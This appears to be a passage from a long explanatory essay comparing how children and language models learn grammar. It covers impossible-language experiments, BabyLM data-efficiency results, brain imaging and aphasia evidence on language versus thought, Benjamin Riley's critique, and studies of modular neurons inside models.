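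A random shuffle adds uncertainty that no learner can remove. Ten different words can come in 3.6 million orders, and nothing in the text reveals which one the program picked. Among the Qwen models, the gap for the random shuffle rose from 33.6 to 39.3 per cent as model size increased from half a billion to 14 billion weights.

Jia and colleagues' results favour Chomsky's prediction that language models can learn impossible languages about as well as real ones. But the larger models had already learned normal English before they saw the altered versions, so they may only have learned to translate between the two. The GPT-2 results are more direct evidence about learning from scratch, and they contradict the claim that models learn every impossible language as easily as English.

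It is also unclear how far people are limited to learning possible languages. Futrell and Mahowald point to a 2003 experiment in which adults learned an impossible version of Italian about as quickly and accurately as the real one. Bolhuis and colleagues cite the same experiment for its brain scans, which suggested that the learners processed the two versions differently. Hunter allows that people may solve such exercises with different mental abilities from those children use to acquire a language. Experiments on adults therefore can't settle what a child could learn, and raising children on an impossible language would be unethical.

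*Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible* (Kallini and Potts, 2025) sees great potential in using language models to study which languages are possible, partly because experiments on people are so limited. Kallini and Potts propose changing the models step by step and watching which changes make impossible languages harder for them to learn. For example, a transformer can look back at thousands of earlier words almost perfectly, and a weaker memory might make it depend more on nearby words, as people seem to. A learner with too few constraints is a poor model of children, but being able to learn languages that no child could is hardly a defect when the question is whether machines can outthink people.

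### What networks learn about distant words

Researchers also intervene inside the network to learn how a model arrives at its predictions, which probabilities alone don't show. Kallini and colleagues ran a model on two sentence openings that differed only in whether the subject was singular or plural. They copied part of the network's internal activity from the plural run into the singular run, then checked whether the model now predicted the plural marker.

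In the early layers, copying the activity at the subject's position was enough to change the prediction. From about the third layer on, the researchers had to copy the activity at the last word before the marker. The network had evidently carried the subject's grammatical number forward to that word, which is what "The keys to the cabinet are" requires. Models trained on the counting languages developed the same mechanism, but more slowly.

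Questions such as "What did the student read?" involve a harder connection. "What" is the object of "read", but it comes at the start of the sentence and leaves a gap after the verb. "This robot, the student made" looks quite different but has the same connection. Many linguists think a single abstract mechanism underlies all such sentences.

*Filling in the Mechanisms* (Desai and Nair, 2026) describes a 2025 study in which Boguraev and colleagues looked for this mechanism in Pythia, a model with 6.9 billion weights. A model should predict an object such as "him" after "Did the teacher like", but a question mark after "Who did the teacher like", because "who" is already the object. They located the internal pattern that signals a missing object and inserted it into sentences of other types. They found evidence that seven types of sentence share part of the mechanism. Patterns from common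 types, such as questions, transferred best to rare ones.

The shared mechanism is less general than the one linguists describe. It worked better when both sentences were about living things, or both about objects, a distinction that a purely grammatical rule would ignore. Desai and Nair found similar limits in a model trained on far less text, and concluded that a learner probably needs some inborn bias towards language to do as well as a child. In an earlier study with an older type of network, extra training on one kind of sentence did not improve performance on the others, although it should have if a single rule governed them all.

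Futrell and Mahowald conclude that whatever biases a learner needs can be softer and less specific to language than Chomsky's school assumed. A soft bias makes some grammars easier to learn without ruling out the rest. Children might still be born with strong constraints that help them learn from much less language than machines do.

Large models have shown that a general learner can acquire grammar if it has enough text, but we can't infer from this how children do it. Sharks can find prey by sensing electric fields and dolphins by listening for echoes, so a biologist couldn't work out how one hunts by studying the other.

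## How much language children and machines need

Machines learned their grammar from far more language than any person ever hears or reads. *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (Frank, 2023) gives rough limits for how much language people encounter. A child who hears a lot of talk takes in up to about a million words a month, or 60 million by age five and 240 million by twenty. Someone who also reads two or three books a week adds more than 10 million words a year and could reach 400 million by twenty. Where adults talk little, a child may hear only 100,000 words a month, or 6 million by five and a little under 30 million by twenty.

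GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020, trained on 500 billion tokens, or about 375 billion words. Current models train on more than 10 trillion words, as Jumelet, Fourtassi and colleagues note in *BabyBabelLM* (2025). Compared with the keen reader and the child who hears little, that gives:

10 trillion ÷ 400 million = 25,000

10 trillion ÷ 30 million ≈ 330,000

A person who read day and night at 238 words a minute would need about 80,000 years to get through 10 trillion words.

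### What the ratio leaves out

A large model's training text covers dozens of languages, along with chemistry, case law and a great deal of computer code, none of which a five-year-old has learned. Models trained on only 100 million words come within a few points of individual people on a standard test of English grammar, so the gap for basic grammar is much smaller than 25,000-fold.

Words are also only part of what a child takes in. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern neural networks, estimates that a four-year-old has taken in about 10<sup>15</sup> bytes through the eyes. The model's ten trillion words, at about six bytes each, come to 6 × 10<sup>13</sup> bytes, so by this count the child has had about 17 times as much data.

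LeCun's total depends on how much data the optic nerves carry. Four years at 11 waking hours a day is about 58 million seconds, so the eyes would have to send some 140 million bits a second to reach his total. At the lower estimate of 10 million bits a second for each eye, the total drops to about 1.4 × 10<sup>14</sup> bytes, little more than twice the model's text. Much of that is repetition, since a toddler may look at the same kitchen for hours.

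Children born blind can talk by the age of four without any visual input. Xie and Alanwar reproduce estimates from the 1980s that put touch at a million bits a second, and hearing and smell at 100,000 each. Over four years these add up to roughly 9 × 10<sup>12</sup> bytes, about a seventh of the model's text. The figures are rough, but they make it hard to believe that the volume of sensory data compensates for children hearing far fewer words than the model is trained on. Byte counts don't capture everything the senses contribute, though. A blind child can ask for a cup and object when given a spoon, while a model in pretraining can't make requests or respond to their results.

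### The BabyLM challenge

BabyLM, a yearly competition that began in 2023, tests what models can learn from a human amount of language. Entrants train a model on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller track. The organisers' 100-million-word collection, described in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026), contains 28 million words from conversations with children, 26 million from children's stories and 22 million from film subtitles. Most of the rest comes from an encyclopedia in simple English. Entrants may use other text within the same word limit.

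The first two competitions let entrants train a model on the same text as many times as they liked. The organisers reasoned that people also revisit in memory what they have heard. Bazin and colleagues object that nobody had justified treating memory as a second hearing. Since 2025 a model may process at most a billion words in total, or 100 million in the smaller track, which usually means ten passes through the text. Choshen and colleagues now consider hundreds of passes implausible as a model of childhood, and add that so many passes favour teams with a lot of computing power.

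Bazin and colleagues cite evidence that children process sentences much as adults do by the age of five, after hearing about 50 million words. Even a model limited to ten passes through 100 million words processes 20 times as many.

The main grammar test, BLiMP, has 67 sets of 1,000 minimal pairs, such as "Mary likes her bike" and "Mary like her bike". Bazin and colleagues report that the best model, GPT-BERT, chose the grammatical sentence in 81 per cent of pairs after training on 10 million words and in 86 per cent after 100 million. Individual people agree with the test's answers about 90 per cent of the time, and their pooled judgements agree 96 per cent of the time. The human figures are approximate because each person saw only 335 of the 67,000 pairs.

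GPT-BERT's results are probably due in part to repeated passes through its training text. It won in 2024, before the limit on passes. A table in Bazin and colleagues' paper gives it 71 per cent at 10 million words instead of 81, and *Looped GPT-BERT* (2026) lists a similar score, 71.7, for a version on the 2026 leaderboard. *Loop Before You Leap* (2026) reports scores between 74.6 and 79.3 for the three official 2026 versions at 100 million words. The versions also differ in their training text and in how the testers scored them, so the limit on passes may not explain the whole drop.

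GPT-BERT also has an advantage over any listener, because part of its training is filling in hidden tokens from the text on both sides, whereas a child has to understand a sentence before the next one ends. The best model trained only to predict the next token, a version of GPT-2, reached 75 per cent after 100 million words.

### Why more text helps less and less

The scores that Bazin and colleagues collected rise quickly at first and then slow down. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

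| Model | 1 million words | 10 million words | 100 million words |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniBERTa | 59% | 73% | 80% |
| ELC-BERT | – | 80% | 85% |
| GPT-2 | – | 66% | 75% |

MiniBERTa's score rose 14 points when its training text grew from 1 million to 10 million words, and another seven when it grew to 100 million. On average, each word added in the second step raised the score about a twentieth as much as each word added in the first.

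Models make most of their early gains on common patterns. Suppose one construction appears once every thousand words and another once every million. In 10 million words, the common one appears 10,000 times and the rare one ten times. Another 90 million words help little with the common construction and still bring the total for the rare one to only a hundred examples. Bazin and colleagues found that models trained on 100 million words did about as well as before on grammar they had already learned, and often no better on grammar they had not. Where a model fails to improve on grammar it hasn't learned, it may have learned a shortcut that works for nearly every sentence, so more text rarely corrects it.

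A bigger network doesn't solve the problem either. In *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers*, Gülbahar, Edman and Fraser (2026) trained models of up to 1.2 billion weights on 10 to 100 million words. Larger models predicted the training text better, but beyond a certain size they stopped improving on the tests, and some got worse, because they were memorising details that didn't carry over to new sentences. A network that sends each token through the same layers many times, which adds computation without adding many weights, was more successful. With 124 million weights, it beat the ordinary network with 1.2 billion on BLiMP.

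### Does it help to talk to a model as to a child?

GPT-2 scored 61 per cent on BLiMP, a grammar test, whether it was trained on 4.3 million words of conversation with children or the same amount of Wikipedia. The two versions also tied on a similar test that used only words common in speech to children. Parents' speech gave no advantage on either test, although parents use short sentences, repeat themselves and talk about what is in front of the child, which ought to make their speech good training text.

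BLiMP mostly covers grammar found in any kind of English, which may be why the source of the training text hardly matters. A transcript also leaves out much of what might help a child, such as pointing and shared glances. Some children learn to talk without much speech addressed to them. Bazin and colleagues mention the Tsimane, a people of the Bolivian Amazon, whose young children rarely hear such speech.

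The type of text matters more on PoSH-Bench, a set of 4,500 minimal pairs that focus on the grammar at issue in the poverty-of-the-stimulus debate. For example, English speakers can shorten "Who do you want to invite?" to "Who do you wanna invite?", but not "Who do you want to win?" to "Who do you wanna win?" GPT-2 scored 65 per cent after training on 10 million words, mostly from speech, and 49 per cent after training on 10 million words from Wikipedia. With 50 million words, the score for the mostly spoken text rose by only four points, to 69 per cent, and the score for Wikipedia rose to 57 per cent.

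The same models stayed close to chance on forming questions, whatever they trained on. In another experiment, a transformer trained on about 10 million words of conversation with children followed the hierarchical rule for questions only 26 per cent of the time. *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* showed that a network can learn that rule from suitable artificial sentences, but the transformer did not learn it from the kind of speech children hear. It also scored 31 per cent, worse than guessing, on pairs such as "Which article did you file without reading?" and "Which article did you file the report without reading?"

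Bazin and colleagues conclude that results from small models don't refute the argument for inborn grammar, since these models don't match people when trained on a human amount of language. They also say that the failure of present models doesn't prove inborn grammar is necessary. A better general learner might succeed with the same text.

### Results from 2026

The 2026 entries have not closed the gap. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) lists ten leading models in the 10-million-word track as of 8 September, with BLiMP scores between 67 and 73 per cent. The model with the highest overall score came from Qiushi Engine, an AI system that read the literature, devised the training methods and ran the experiments itself. Its second model improved on its first by 0.23 points out of 100. In the 100-million-word track, the best English score in early May was 80.75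 per cent, according to *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026).

Knowledge of the world lags further behind. The ten models scored between 36 and 41 per cent on a test of everyday physical actions, where guessing gives 37.5 per cent. Another test, EWoK, measures whether a model can tell plausible situations from implausible ones, and guessing gives 50 per cent. The best EWoK result with 100 million words of training was 59.5 per cent, according to *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026).

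Pictures and conversation have not helped models so far. Until 2026 the competition had separate tracks for models that trained on images with captions and for models that got feedback from a larger model. Choshen and colleagues report that no entry with images beat the organisers' own models, and that no entry with feedback beat those in the main track. This is weak evidence against the idea that children's advantage comes from seeing and interacting, since captioned images offer much less than time with a parent does.

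Some of the best small models do well partly because of much larger ones. *Qwenfant* (2026) describes a small model that ranked first in the multilingual track at the time of submission. A large language model had condensed and translated its training text. The small model stayed within its word limit, but the large one had been trained on an enormous amount of data.

### One family's conversation

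Feng, Tan and Frank (2026), in *Baby Scale*, trained models on what individual children actually heard. They used transcripts of videos recorded from the child's point of view in 20 English-speaking homes, when the children were between six months and three years old. They trained one model per family and another on all the families together, then tested them only on words that occurred in the recordings. These are the results for one version of GPT-2, where guessing gives 50 per cent:

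| Training text | Tokens | Grammar | World knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average family | 142,000 | 55.2% | 50.2% |
| Largest single family | 726,000 | 58.1% | 50.1% |
| All 20 families | 2.8 million | 67.1% | 50.1% |

The models' grammar improved with more conversation, but their world knowledge did not. Feng and colleagues suggest that talk at home may be too narrow to teach a model about the wider world. People also seldom say what everyone present can see. Few parents tell a toddler that a dropped cup falls, for example, because the toddler has already seen it happen.

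The recordings cover only a small part of what each child heard. Even combined, their 2.8 million tokens would be less than three months of speech in a talkative home. So the study doesn't show that a model trained on a whole childhood of conversation would lack knowledge of the world. Models improved on all four of the study's tests when they trained on 10 to 200 million tokens of invented conversations with children. But GPT-4 wrote those conversations, and it probably spelled out much that real families leave unsaid.

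Models trained on talk from different families differed by several points in their scores, even when the amount of talk was similar. Varied sentence patterns and more speech from the child were among the features associated with better results. Studies of real children have likewise found that the quality of speech matters as well as the quantity. But the models were poor at predicting the order in which children learn words, doing no better than a count of how often each word occurs.

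### Poor learners or late starters?

The results so far support the view that networks generalise badly. In one experiment that Bazin and colleagues describe, researchers train a model to sort sentences by a label that fits two rules equally well, a superficial one such as "'the' comes before 'a'" and a grammatical one such as "the main verb ends in -ing". They then give it sentences on which the rules disagree. Scores run from −1, if the model always follows the superficial rule, to 1, if it always follows the grammatical one. The best early BabyLM entry scored about 0.1 after training on 100 million words. Most entries leaned towards the superficial rule.

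A learner like that needs many examples because it keeps choosing rules that fail on the next unusual sentence. The Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics' *Brains over Bots* describes a similar theory, in which children's advantage over AI comes from how they learn rather than how much information they receive.

Defenders of the machines reply that newborns don't start from scratch, because evolution shaped the brain over hundreds of millions of years. Frank says infants may be born with some knowledge of objects, people and events, or with brains wired to acquire it quickly. If pretraining does for a model what evolution did for a child, the fair comparison is between a child and a pretrained model, each given a few examples of something new. Large models can often learn a new task from a few examples in a prompt, an ability that Frank says appears only after training on very large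 amounts of text.

Evolution can't have given children anything like the amount of information a trained model stores from text, though. The human genome has about 3 billion letters at 2 bits each, or 750 million bytes, and only part of it concerns the brain. A model with 70 billion weights at 2 bytes each takes up 140 billion bytes, nearly 190 times as much as the whole genome. People must inherit mostly a plan for a good learner, perhaps with a few basic expectations about the world. Evolution is therefore more like the years engineers have spent finding network designs that work than like reading trillions of words.

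Children also learn things that evolution had no time to prepare them for, such as algebra or the rules of a new board game. This supports the view that they generalise better, but doesn't prove it, because a child who already understands objects, turns and goals has a head start on any board game. In MIT's *What children can teach us about building better AI*, the cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum says that "humans are intelligent from the start" and build on simple abilities, while today's AI can start out very dumb and become very smart.

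Both sides can accept that a newborn learns better than an untrained network. They disagree about whether this is because networks learn in a flawed way or because evolution gives the newborn a head start that pretraining can replace. Present evidence doesn't settle this, since nobody can raise a child without an evolved brain or give a network an equivalent one.

### What a wasteful learner can still do

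Machines need far more examples than people do to learn the same thing, but in widely used languages and well-documented subjects they get through so many more that they still end up knowing more. A learner that needs a thousand times as many examples as another will still learn more if it gets through a million times as many. Developers also train a model only once, and every copy starts with the result, whereas each child has to learn to read from the beginning. Where data is plentiful, inefficient learning is therefore a weak objection to the claim that machines can outthink people.

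The objection is much stronger where data is scarce. Jumelet and colleagues gathered text suitable for children in 45 languages. They aimed for the equivalent of 100 million English words in each, but reached that in only nine, and for 21 languages they found about a million. After training on a million words of English, MiniBERTa scored 59 per cent on BLiMP.

Choosing the text carefully can make up for some of the shortage, but only if someone already knows which facts the model lacks. *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (Song, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition whose winners could use 102 million words of Chinese, with no limit on how many times their model went through them. They included nearly 7 million words of facts, mainly about how characters sound and what parts they contain, and trained the model on their text 60 times. It scored 92 per cent on questions about characters,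 while Qwen3-0.6B, which was trained on far more text, scored 61 per cent.

Larger models can write extra training text for smaller ones, but they can't supply facts that nobody has recorded. Reinforcement learning can provide extra practice, but only where something can score the attempts. For a disease with forty known patients, there is little to read and no quick way to check a new diagnosis. A machine would have to rely on what it had learned about other diseases, as a doctor does, so its ability to generalise would matter more than how much it had read.

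## Language and thought in the human brain, and what follows for machines

How much a machine's fluency reveals about its ability to think depends partly on how closely language and thought are connected in people. If people reason in a language such as English or Chinese, a machine that has mastered that language has the medium of thought, and perhaps much of thought itself. If the brain handles language and reasoning separately, a machine might have one without the other. Neuroscientists have tested whether the two are separate by scanning healthy people and studying people who lost their language through brain damage.

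### How scans identify the language network

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen, which show roughly where neurons are more active. Someone who reads a sentence in the scanner is also seeing and paying attention, so one scan can't show which activity is related to language. Researchers therefore compare brain activity when the person reads ordinary sentences and when they read lists of made-up words such as "tep" and "ag". Both tasks require eyesight and attention, but only the sentences have grammar and meaning. The areas that respond more strongly to the sentences are that person's language network, and researchers call the comparison a localizer.

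The brain's language network covers parts of the frontal and temporal lobes, usually on the left side. *Do Large Language Models Think Like the Brain?* (2025) cites evidence that the network's layout is stable across 45 languages and that it responds to both speech and writing. Quanta Magazine's *The Polyglot Neuroscientist Resolving How the Brain Parses Language* reports that Evelina Fedorenko, the MIT neuroscientist whose laboratory did much of this work, and her colleagues have scanned about 1,400 people. The network would be about the size of a strawberry if it were gathered into one lump.

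The language network's position varies from person to person, so researchers first locate it in each individual and then give the same individual other tasks. Mahowald and colleagues list many tasks that barely activate it, including arithmetic, logic, reading computer code, listening to music and working out what someone else believes. The multiple demand network responds instead to mathematics, code and unfamiliar problems, while a separate network handles theory of mind, the ability to reason about other people's thoughts. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) describes a different test for locating the theory of mind network, in which people read stories about someone with a false belief, then stories about a picture that contains false information. Both kinds of story involve something untrue, but only the first requires thinking about a mind.

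Logic was the hardest case to test, because a logical argument looks so much like language. Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence from formal logical reasoning reveals that the language of thought is not natural language*, compared easy and hard deductions with nearly the same wording. An easy one might be: "If the parcel is heavy, it isn't cheap. The parcel is heavy. So it isn't cheap." A harder one would keep the first sentence and continue: "The parcel is cheap. So it isn't heavy." If the language network did the deducing, it should have responded more strongly to the harder deductions, but it showed little or no increase.

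The same study tested induction, or inferring a rule from examples. People saw the list 5, 7 turn into 7, 5, 7 and had to work out that the last number is copied to the front. The language network again stayed quiet, while the multiple demand network became more active than when people applied a rule they already knew. Deduction used neither network but drew on other regions. This surprised researchers who had expected the multiple demand network to handle all logic. According to PsyPost's *Neuroscientists reveal that logical reasoning does not require language*, the scans covered 29 healthy adults.

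Fedorenko describes the language network as an interface. It stores the links between words and meanings and the rules for combining words, while other parts of the brain do the thinking. She told Quanta Magazine that it handles chunks of at most eight to ten words and responds as strongly to "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" as to a sensible sentence. She calls it "a pretty shallow system", much like an early language model.

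### What people can do after losing language

Brain scans show which areas are active during a task but not which ones the task requires. Better evidence comes from aphasia, a loss of language that usually follows a stroke. In its most severe form, global aphasia, people can neither produce nor understand more than a few words. Yet Mahowald and colleagues report that some people with severe aphasia can still play chess, do arithmetic and reason about cause and effect. Xie and Alanwar report that some can also do algebra.

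Kean and colleagues gave two such patients versions of the number-list puzzles. Both had scored at or below chance in understanding spoken and written sentences, so the researchers presented the puzzles without words. MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences' *Separating logic and language* reports that the patients did as well as a comparison group and could use gestures or a sketch to convey the rules they had found. On a test in which people complete a pattern of geometric shapes, the patients, aged 50 and 78, scored 26 and 25 out of 30.

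Even two cases are strong evidence against the view that reasoning always requires language, because if it did, nobody in this condition could solve such puzzles. They are weaker evidence about how people learn to reason, since both patients had used language for decades before their injuries. Kean and colleagues say their results don't settle whether children need language to acquire logical concepts.

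In 2024 Fedorenko, Steven Piantadosi and Edward Gibson drew this evidence together in the *Nature* article "Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought". According to Scientific American, they concluded that even the highest levels of cognition can proceed without words. They also argued that languages have the features of a good communication code. Words that depend on each other tend to be close together, which makes sentences easier to process. Ambiguous words cause little trouble because a listener can usually tell from context whether "bank" means a riverside or a business.

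The argument about efficient codes is weaker than the evidence from aphasia, because a good code for communication can also be useful for thinking. Written numerals, for example, are convenient for telling a customer the price, but they also let people do long division that they could never do in their heads.

### When worse language goes with worse reasoning

Studies of larger groups point the other way. Baldo, Paulraj and colleagues (2015), in *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia*, examined the records of 60 people, 37 with aphasia and 23 without, who had each had a single stroke in the left side of the brain. All had taken tests that needed few or no words. In Picture Arrangement, which takes reasoning, they put drawings in order to tell a story. In Picture Completion, they pointed to what was missing from a drawing, such as a number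 on a keypad. In a third test, they matched photographs of faces.

Another 81 people, 46 of them with aphasia, had taken a card-sorting test. The cards show shapes that vary in number, colour and form, and the person has to work out the sorting rule from the examiner's replies of "correct" or "incorrect". The examiner then changes the rule without warning. The test has six rounds.

| Test | With aphasia | Without aphasia |
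|---|---|---|
| Picture Arrangement | 34.8% | 60.8% |
| Picture Completion | 49.0% | 68.5% |
| Matching faces | 81% | 84% |
| Card sorting, rounds completed | 2.6 | 4.4 |

After adjusting for age, education, time since the stroke and the size of the injury, Baldo and colleagues found a significant difference on Picture Arrangement but not on Picture Completion or faces. They took this to mean that aphasia affects reasoning in particular. They also found a significant difference on card sorting. People who understood speech better tended to complete more rounds, with a correlation of 0.46, so comprehension accounted for about a fifth of the variation in scores. The correlation for Picture Arrangement was only 0.27, or about 7 per cent of the variation.

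The contrast between the two picture tests is less clear than it sounds. People with aphasia scored 26 points lower on the reasoning test, but also nearly 20 points lower on the other. By the test's norms for each age group, five of the 37 were seriously impaired in Picture Arrangement and seven in Picture Completion. The people with aphasia also had injuries more than four times as large on average, at 136 cubic centimetres against 31.5. Statistical adjustment can account for some of that difference, but a large stroke may damage both language areas and neighbouring reasoning areas. Baldo and colleagues acknowledge that overlapping networks could explain part of the pattern.

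In the card-sorting group, none of the seven people whose aphasia most severely affected their ability to understand and produce meaningful language completed more than one round. Many people whose main difficulty was grammar did well, and Baldo and colleagues think this explains the famous single cases of intact reasoning. Those patients had lost grammar but could still match words to pictures, so they might also have kept some inner speech. This objection may apply to Kean and colleagues' patients too, since people who can't understand sentences may still understand many single words.

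Baldo and colleagues also describe a woman they call Chelsea, who was born deaf in a rural area and had no hearing aids, sign language or schooling until she was 32. She then learned many words but very little grammar. Her scores on jigsaws and block patterns were average or better. On a test of visual patterns, she solved every item that needed only a matching piece, but only 20 per cent of those that required reasoning about how shapes were related. Her parents, who had left school early, had normal scores. But Chelsea had missed three decades of conversation as well as language, so her case can't separate the effects of having no words from those of never having been told anything.

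Experiments with healthy people avoid the problem of brain damage. People who repeat nonsense syllables while solving a problem often do worse, while tapping a rhythm disrupts them much less. Baldo and colleagues suggest that inner speech helps people keep information in mind and direct their attention. Inner speech doesn't seem to help everyone. In one study, it hindered East Asian Americans on some non-verbal tasks. Kean and colleagues believe that both the correlations in aphasia and the interference experiments have straightforward alternative explanations.

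The two groups disagree less than their titles suggest. Baldo and colleagues say that language supports complex reasoning, but explicitly do not claim that it is indispensable. Similarly, an engineer who loses her notebook will make more mistakes in a long calculation, even though she does the calculating herself.

Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten (2026), in *How Important Is Language for Human-Like Intelligence?*, argue that language plays a larger role in thought. They accept that adult brains process language in specialised areas but deny that the rest of thought is therefore independent of language. Deaf children who grow up without a conventional sign language have trouble reasoning about other people's beliefs, whereas adults who lose language to a stroke generally don't. Language may therefore help develop an ability that later works without it. They also point out that people who have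 never learned number words struggle to keep track of exact quantities, even if everyone around them counts.

### Is there a single language network?

Some neuroscientists doubt that scans have isolated the language system. Drijvers, Small and Skipper (2025), in *Language is widely distributed throughout the brain*, object that the localizer is circular, because researchers define the network by its response to sentences and then test the same regions for selectivity to language. They also object to averaging, because each region contains many small areas that may behave differently, and because the response to a particular kind of grammar, measured separately, can extend across the whole brain. They see the supposed network as a set of hubs that coordinate a changing collection of other regions, and they doubt that it could understand text if someone cut it out and put it in a vat.

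It would be circular to use the localizer to select regions that respond to sentences and then report that response as a finding. It isn't circular to find that the same regions show little or no response to arithmetic, because the selection didn't rule out a response. Averaging is a more serious problem, because it could hide a small area that does arithmetic. But some people with aphasia have lost most of their language and can still reason, and this evidence doesn't depend on a localizer or on how widely language is spread through the brain.

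Fedorenko may also agree with part of the vat argument. If the network only links words to meanings stored elsewhere, it would understand very little by itself.

### Formal and functional competence since 2023

Mahowald and colleagues based their distinction between formal and functional competence on this research. Formal competence, which the language network supports, covers rules and oddities, such as English allowing "a beautiful five days in New York" but not "a five days". They divided functional competence, which draws on the rest of the brain, into formal reasoning, knowledge of the world, keeping track of a situation, and social understanding.

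They judged the models of the time to be close to human level in formal language skills in English but inconsistent in all functional ones. That assessment is out of date, since Genewein and colleagues now consider models superhuman in many respects.

Their diagnosis has held up better. They argued that predicting the next word is enough to learn the form of a language but not necessarily to use it well, and noted that developers were already turning to more specialised training. Much of the later progress came from reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks with checkable answers, which *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) describes. This fits the view that reasoning is distinct from fluency. It doesn't show that prediction alone would have failed, because developers changed their methods before anyone found the limit of what prediction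 could do.

Lupyan and colleagues think it would be a mistake to conclude from the distinction, as people often do, that a model's medical diagnoses are independent of language. Diagnosing a patient and making a verb agree with its subject are different tasks, and a model probably uses different mechanisms for them, but it learned its medicine from text.

### Benjamin Riley's argument

In November 2025 Benjamin Riley, the founder of a venture called Cognitive Resonance, used the brain research to argue that the AI industry was on the wrong track. His essay in The Verge attracted wide attention, and a federal court cited it within days. The argument has three steps:

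1. In people, thought is largely independent of language. Scans and aphasia show this, and so do babies, who explore and learn before they can talk.
2. Systems such as ChatGPT are models of language. They find correlations between words in enormous amounts of text and use them to predict what comes next.
3. Therefore, more text and more computing power will not turn them into something as intelligent as a person.

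In *Large Language Models Will Never Be Intelligent, Expert Says*, Landymore quotes Riley's claim that the models "emulate the communicative function of language" and not the separate process of reasoning. Riley said that a person without language can still think, fall in love and move about the world, whereas a language model would have nothing left. He also predicted that such systems would only ever rearrange existing ideas. AI's recent discoveries in mathematics test that prediction.

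The evidence for the first step is good, at least for adults. But "language" means different things in the first two steps. In the first, it means the work of the brain's language network, which matches words to meanings and puts them in order. In the second, it means text, and people write text with their whole brain. When an accountant writes "The total is £418", her language network supplies the wording, but another part of her brain did the sum. A model that can reliably predict "418" has to reproduce the result of the sum as well as the style of the sentence.

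rollofthedice2, in *The Larger Language Mistake*, a reply to Riley published on Substack, makes a similar point: two abilities can occupy separate areas of the brain without leaving separate traces in what people write. Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson themselves wrote that language "reflects" the sophistication of human thought, and a reflection carries information about the thing reflected. Their paper therefore doesn't support the step from separate brain networks to text that contains no reasoning.

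Fedorenko's description of the brain's language network suggests that a machine modelling only that network could not follow text for more than about ten words, and would treat "Three boxes of six eggs make seventeen" as no worse than the same sentence with "eighteen". Today's models plainly do not have these limits.

The objection shows only that Riley's conclusion doesn't follow from facts about the brain. A model might still have memorised the sums rather than learned to reason from text, so researchers have to examine the models themselves. Riley's second step also describes only pretraining, whereas reinforcement learning rewards a correct answer whether or not the working resembles anything a person wrote.

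In a Substack post responding to his critics, Riley argued that people know many things they can't put into words, such as how to ride a bicycle, so even a complete collection of human writing would be a limited source. He also defended comparing machines with the brain, on the grounds that intelligence is a fuzzy concept and human thinking is the best standard available for judging a machine. Since artificial neural networks began as an attempt to model the brain, he found it strange to set neuroscience aside when it became inconvenient. He said his central claim was that "scaling up linguistic data will not be sufficient" to produce the omniscient machines that the industry promises.

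That last claim is narrower than the original and may well be true, but it no longer counts for much against current systems, because their developers do much more than add text. The brain is a reasonable standard for what a machine should be able to do, but the machine doesn't have to do it in the same way. If we judge by results, a machine's proof of a theorem counts even if its internal arrangement is unfamiliar. Still, Riley's appeal to the brain raises a good question about whether language models have anything like the brain's separate parts.

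### Looking for separate parts inside models

In 2025, AlKhamissi and colleagues at EPFL, a Swiss technical university, applied the neuroscientists' method to language models. They gave the models sentences and lists of non-words and picked out the artificial neurons that responded more to the sentences. Disabling those neurons made the models worse at language. The same approach gave mixed results for reasoning. Another 2025 study by AlKhamissi and colleagues followed models through training and compared their internal activity with that of the human language network. The match depended mainly on how well the models had learned the formal rules of language, and less on their world knowledge and reasoning.

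The most detailed search so far is *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026), an MIT study that Fedorenko helped to lead. The researchers tested six open models with 24 to 123 billion weights on 46 tasks. Eight tasks covered language, 20 formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), nine physical reasoning and nine social reasoning. Each task consisted of pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers, such as "86 + 15 =" and "86 + 16 =".

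For every neuron, they calculated a score:

score = (activity on the original − activity on the alternative) × effect on the answer

Suppose a neuron has an activity of 2.0 on the first sum and 0.5 on the second, and each unit of its activity raises the model's preference for the right answer by 0.4. Its score is the difference in activity, 1.5, multiplied by 0.4, which is 0.6. A neuron scores zero if its activity is the same for both sums or if it has no influence on the answer. Han and colleagues then listed the top-scoring 0.1 per cent of neurons for each task and compared the lists.

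Overlap is the number of neurons on both lists divided by the number on at least one. It averaged 12.9 per cent for two tasks of the same kind and 3.0 per cent for tasks of different kinds. If each list had 100 neurons, that would be about 23 shared neurons in the first case and six in the second. When a program grouped the tasks by overlap alone, its groups largely matched the four kinds.

To check that the neurons mattered, Han and colleagues replaced their activity with the values from the alternative problem and tested the model again on all the other tasks. These were the average falls in accuracy:

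| Neurons replaced | Other tasks of the same kind | Tasks of other kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

Models with damaged language neurons made grammatical mistakes but mostly still reasoned correctly. Models with damaged physical-reasoning neurons reached wrong conclusions but still wrote well-formed English. The second result counts against the idea that fluency requires thought.

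The first result is relevant to Riley's comparison because Han and colleagues removed part of a model's language ability and much of its reasoning remained. But they disabled only a tiny share of the neurons, and the model still had to read each question, so they were far from removing language altogether.

They also ran the analysis on GPT-2, which can write grammatical English but did no better than chance on the reasoning tasks. It had a broad division between language and everything else, but none among the three kinds of reasoning. Since GPT-2 can represent the meanings of words about objects and people, the finer divisions in the larger models probably reflect more than differences in vocabulary. Separate controls for similarity of meaning supported this.

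Nobody designed these divisions into the models. Han and colleagues suggest that they arise because different computations would otherwise interfere with each other. To predict the last page of a detective novel, a model may have to rule out suspects by logic, guess at motives and work out whether a bullet could have passed through a window. If the same neurons did all three, training that improved one skill could damage another. The brain may be divided for the same reason, although it also has to save energy, and a model's neurons are under no comparable pressure.

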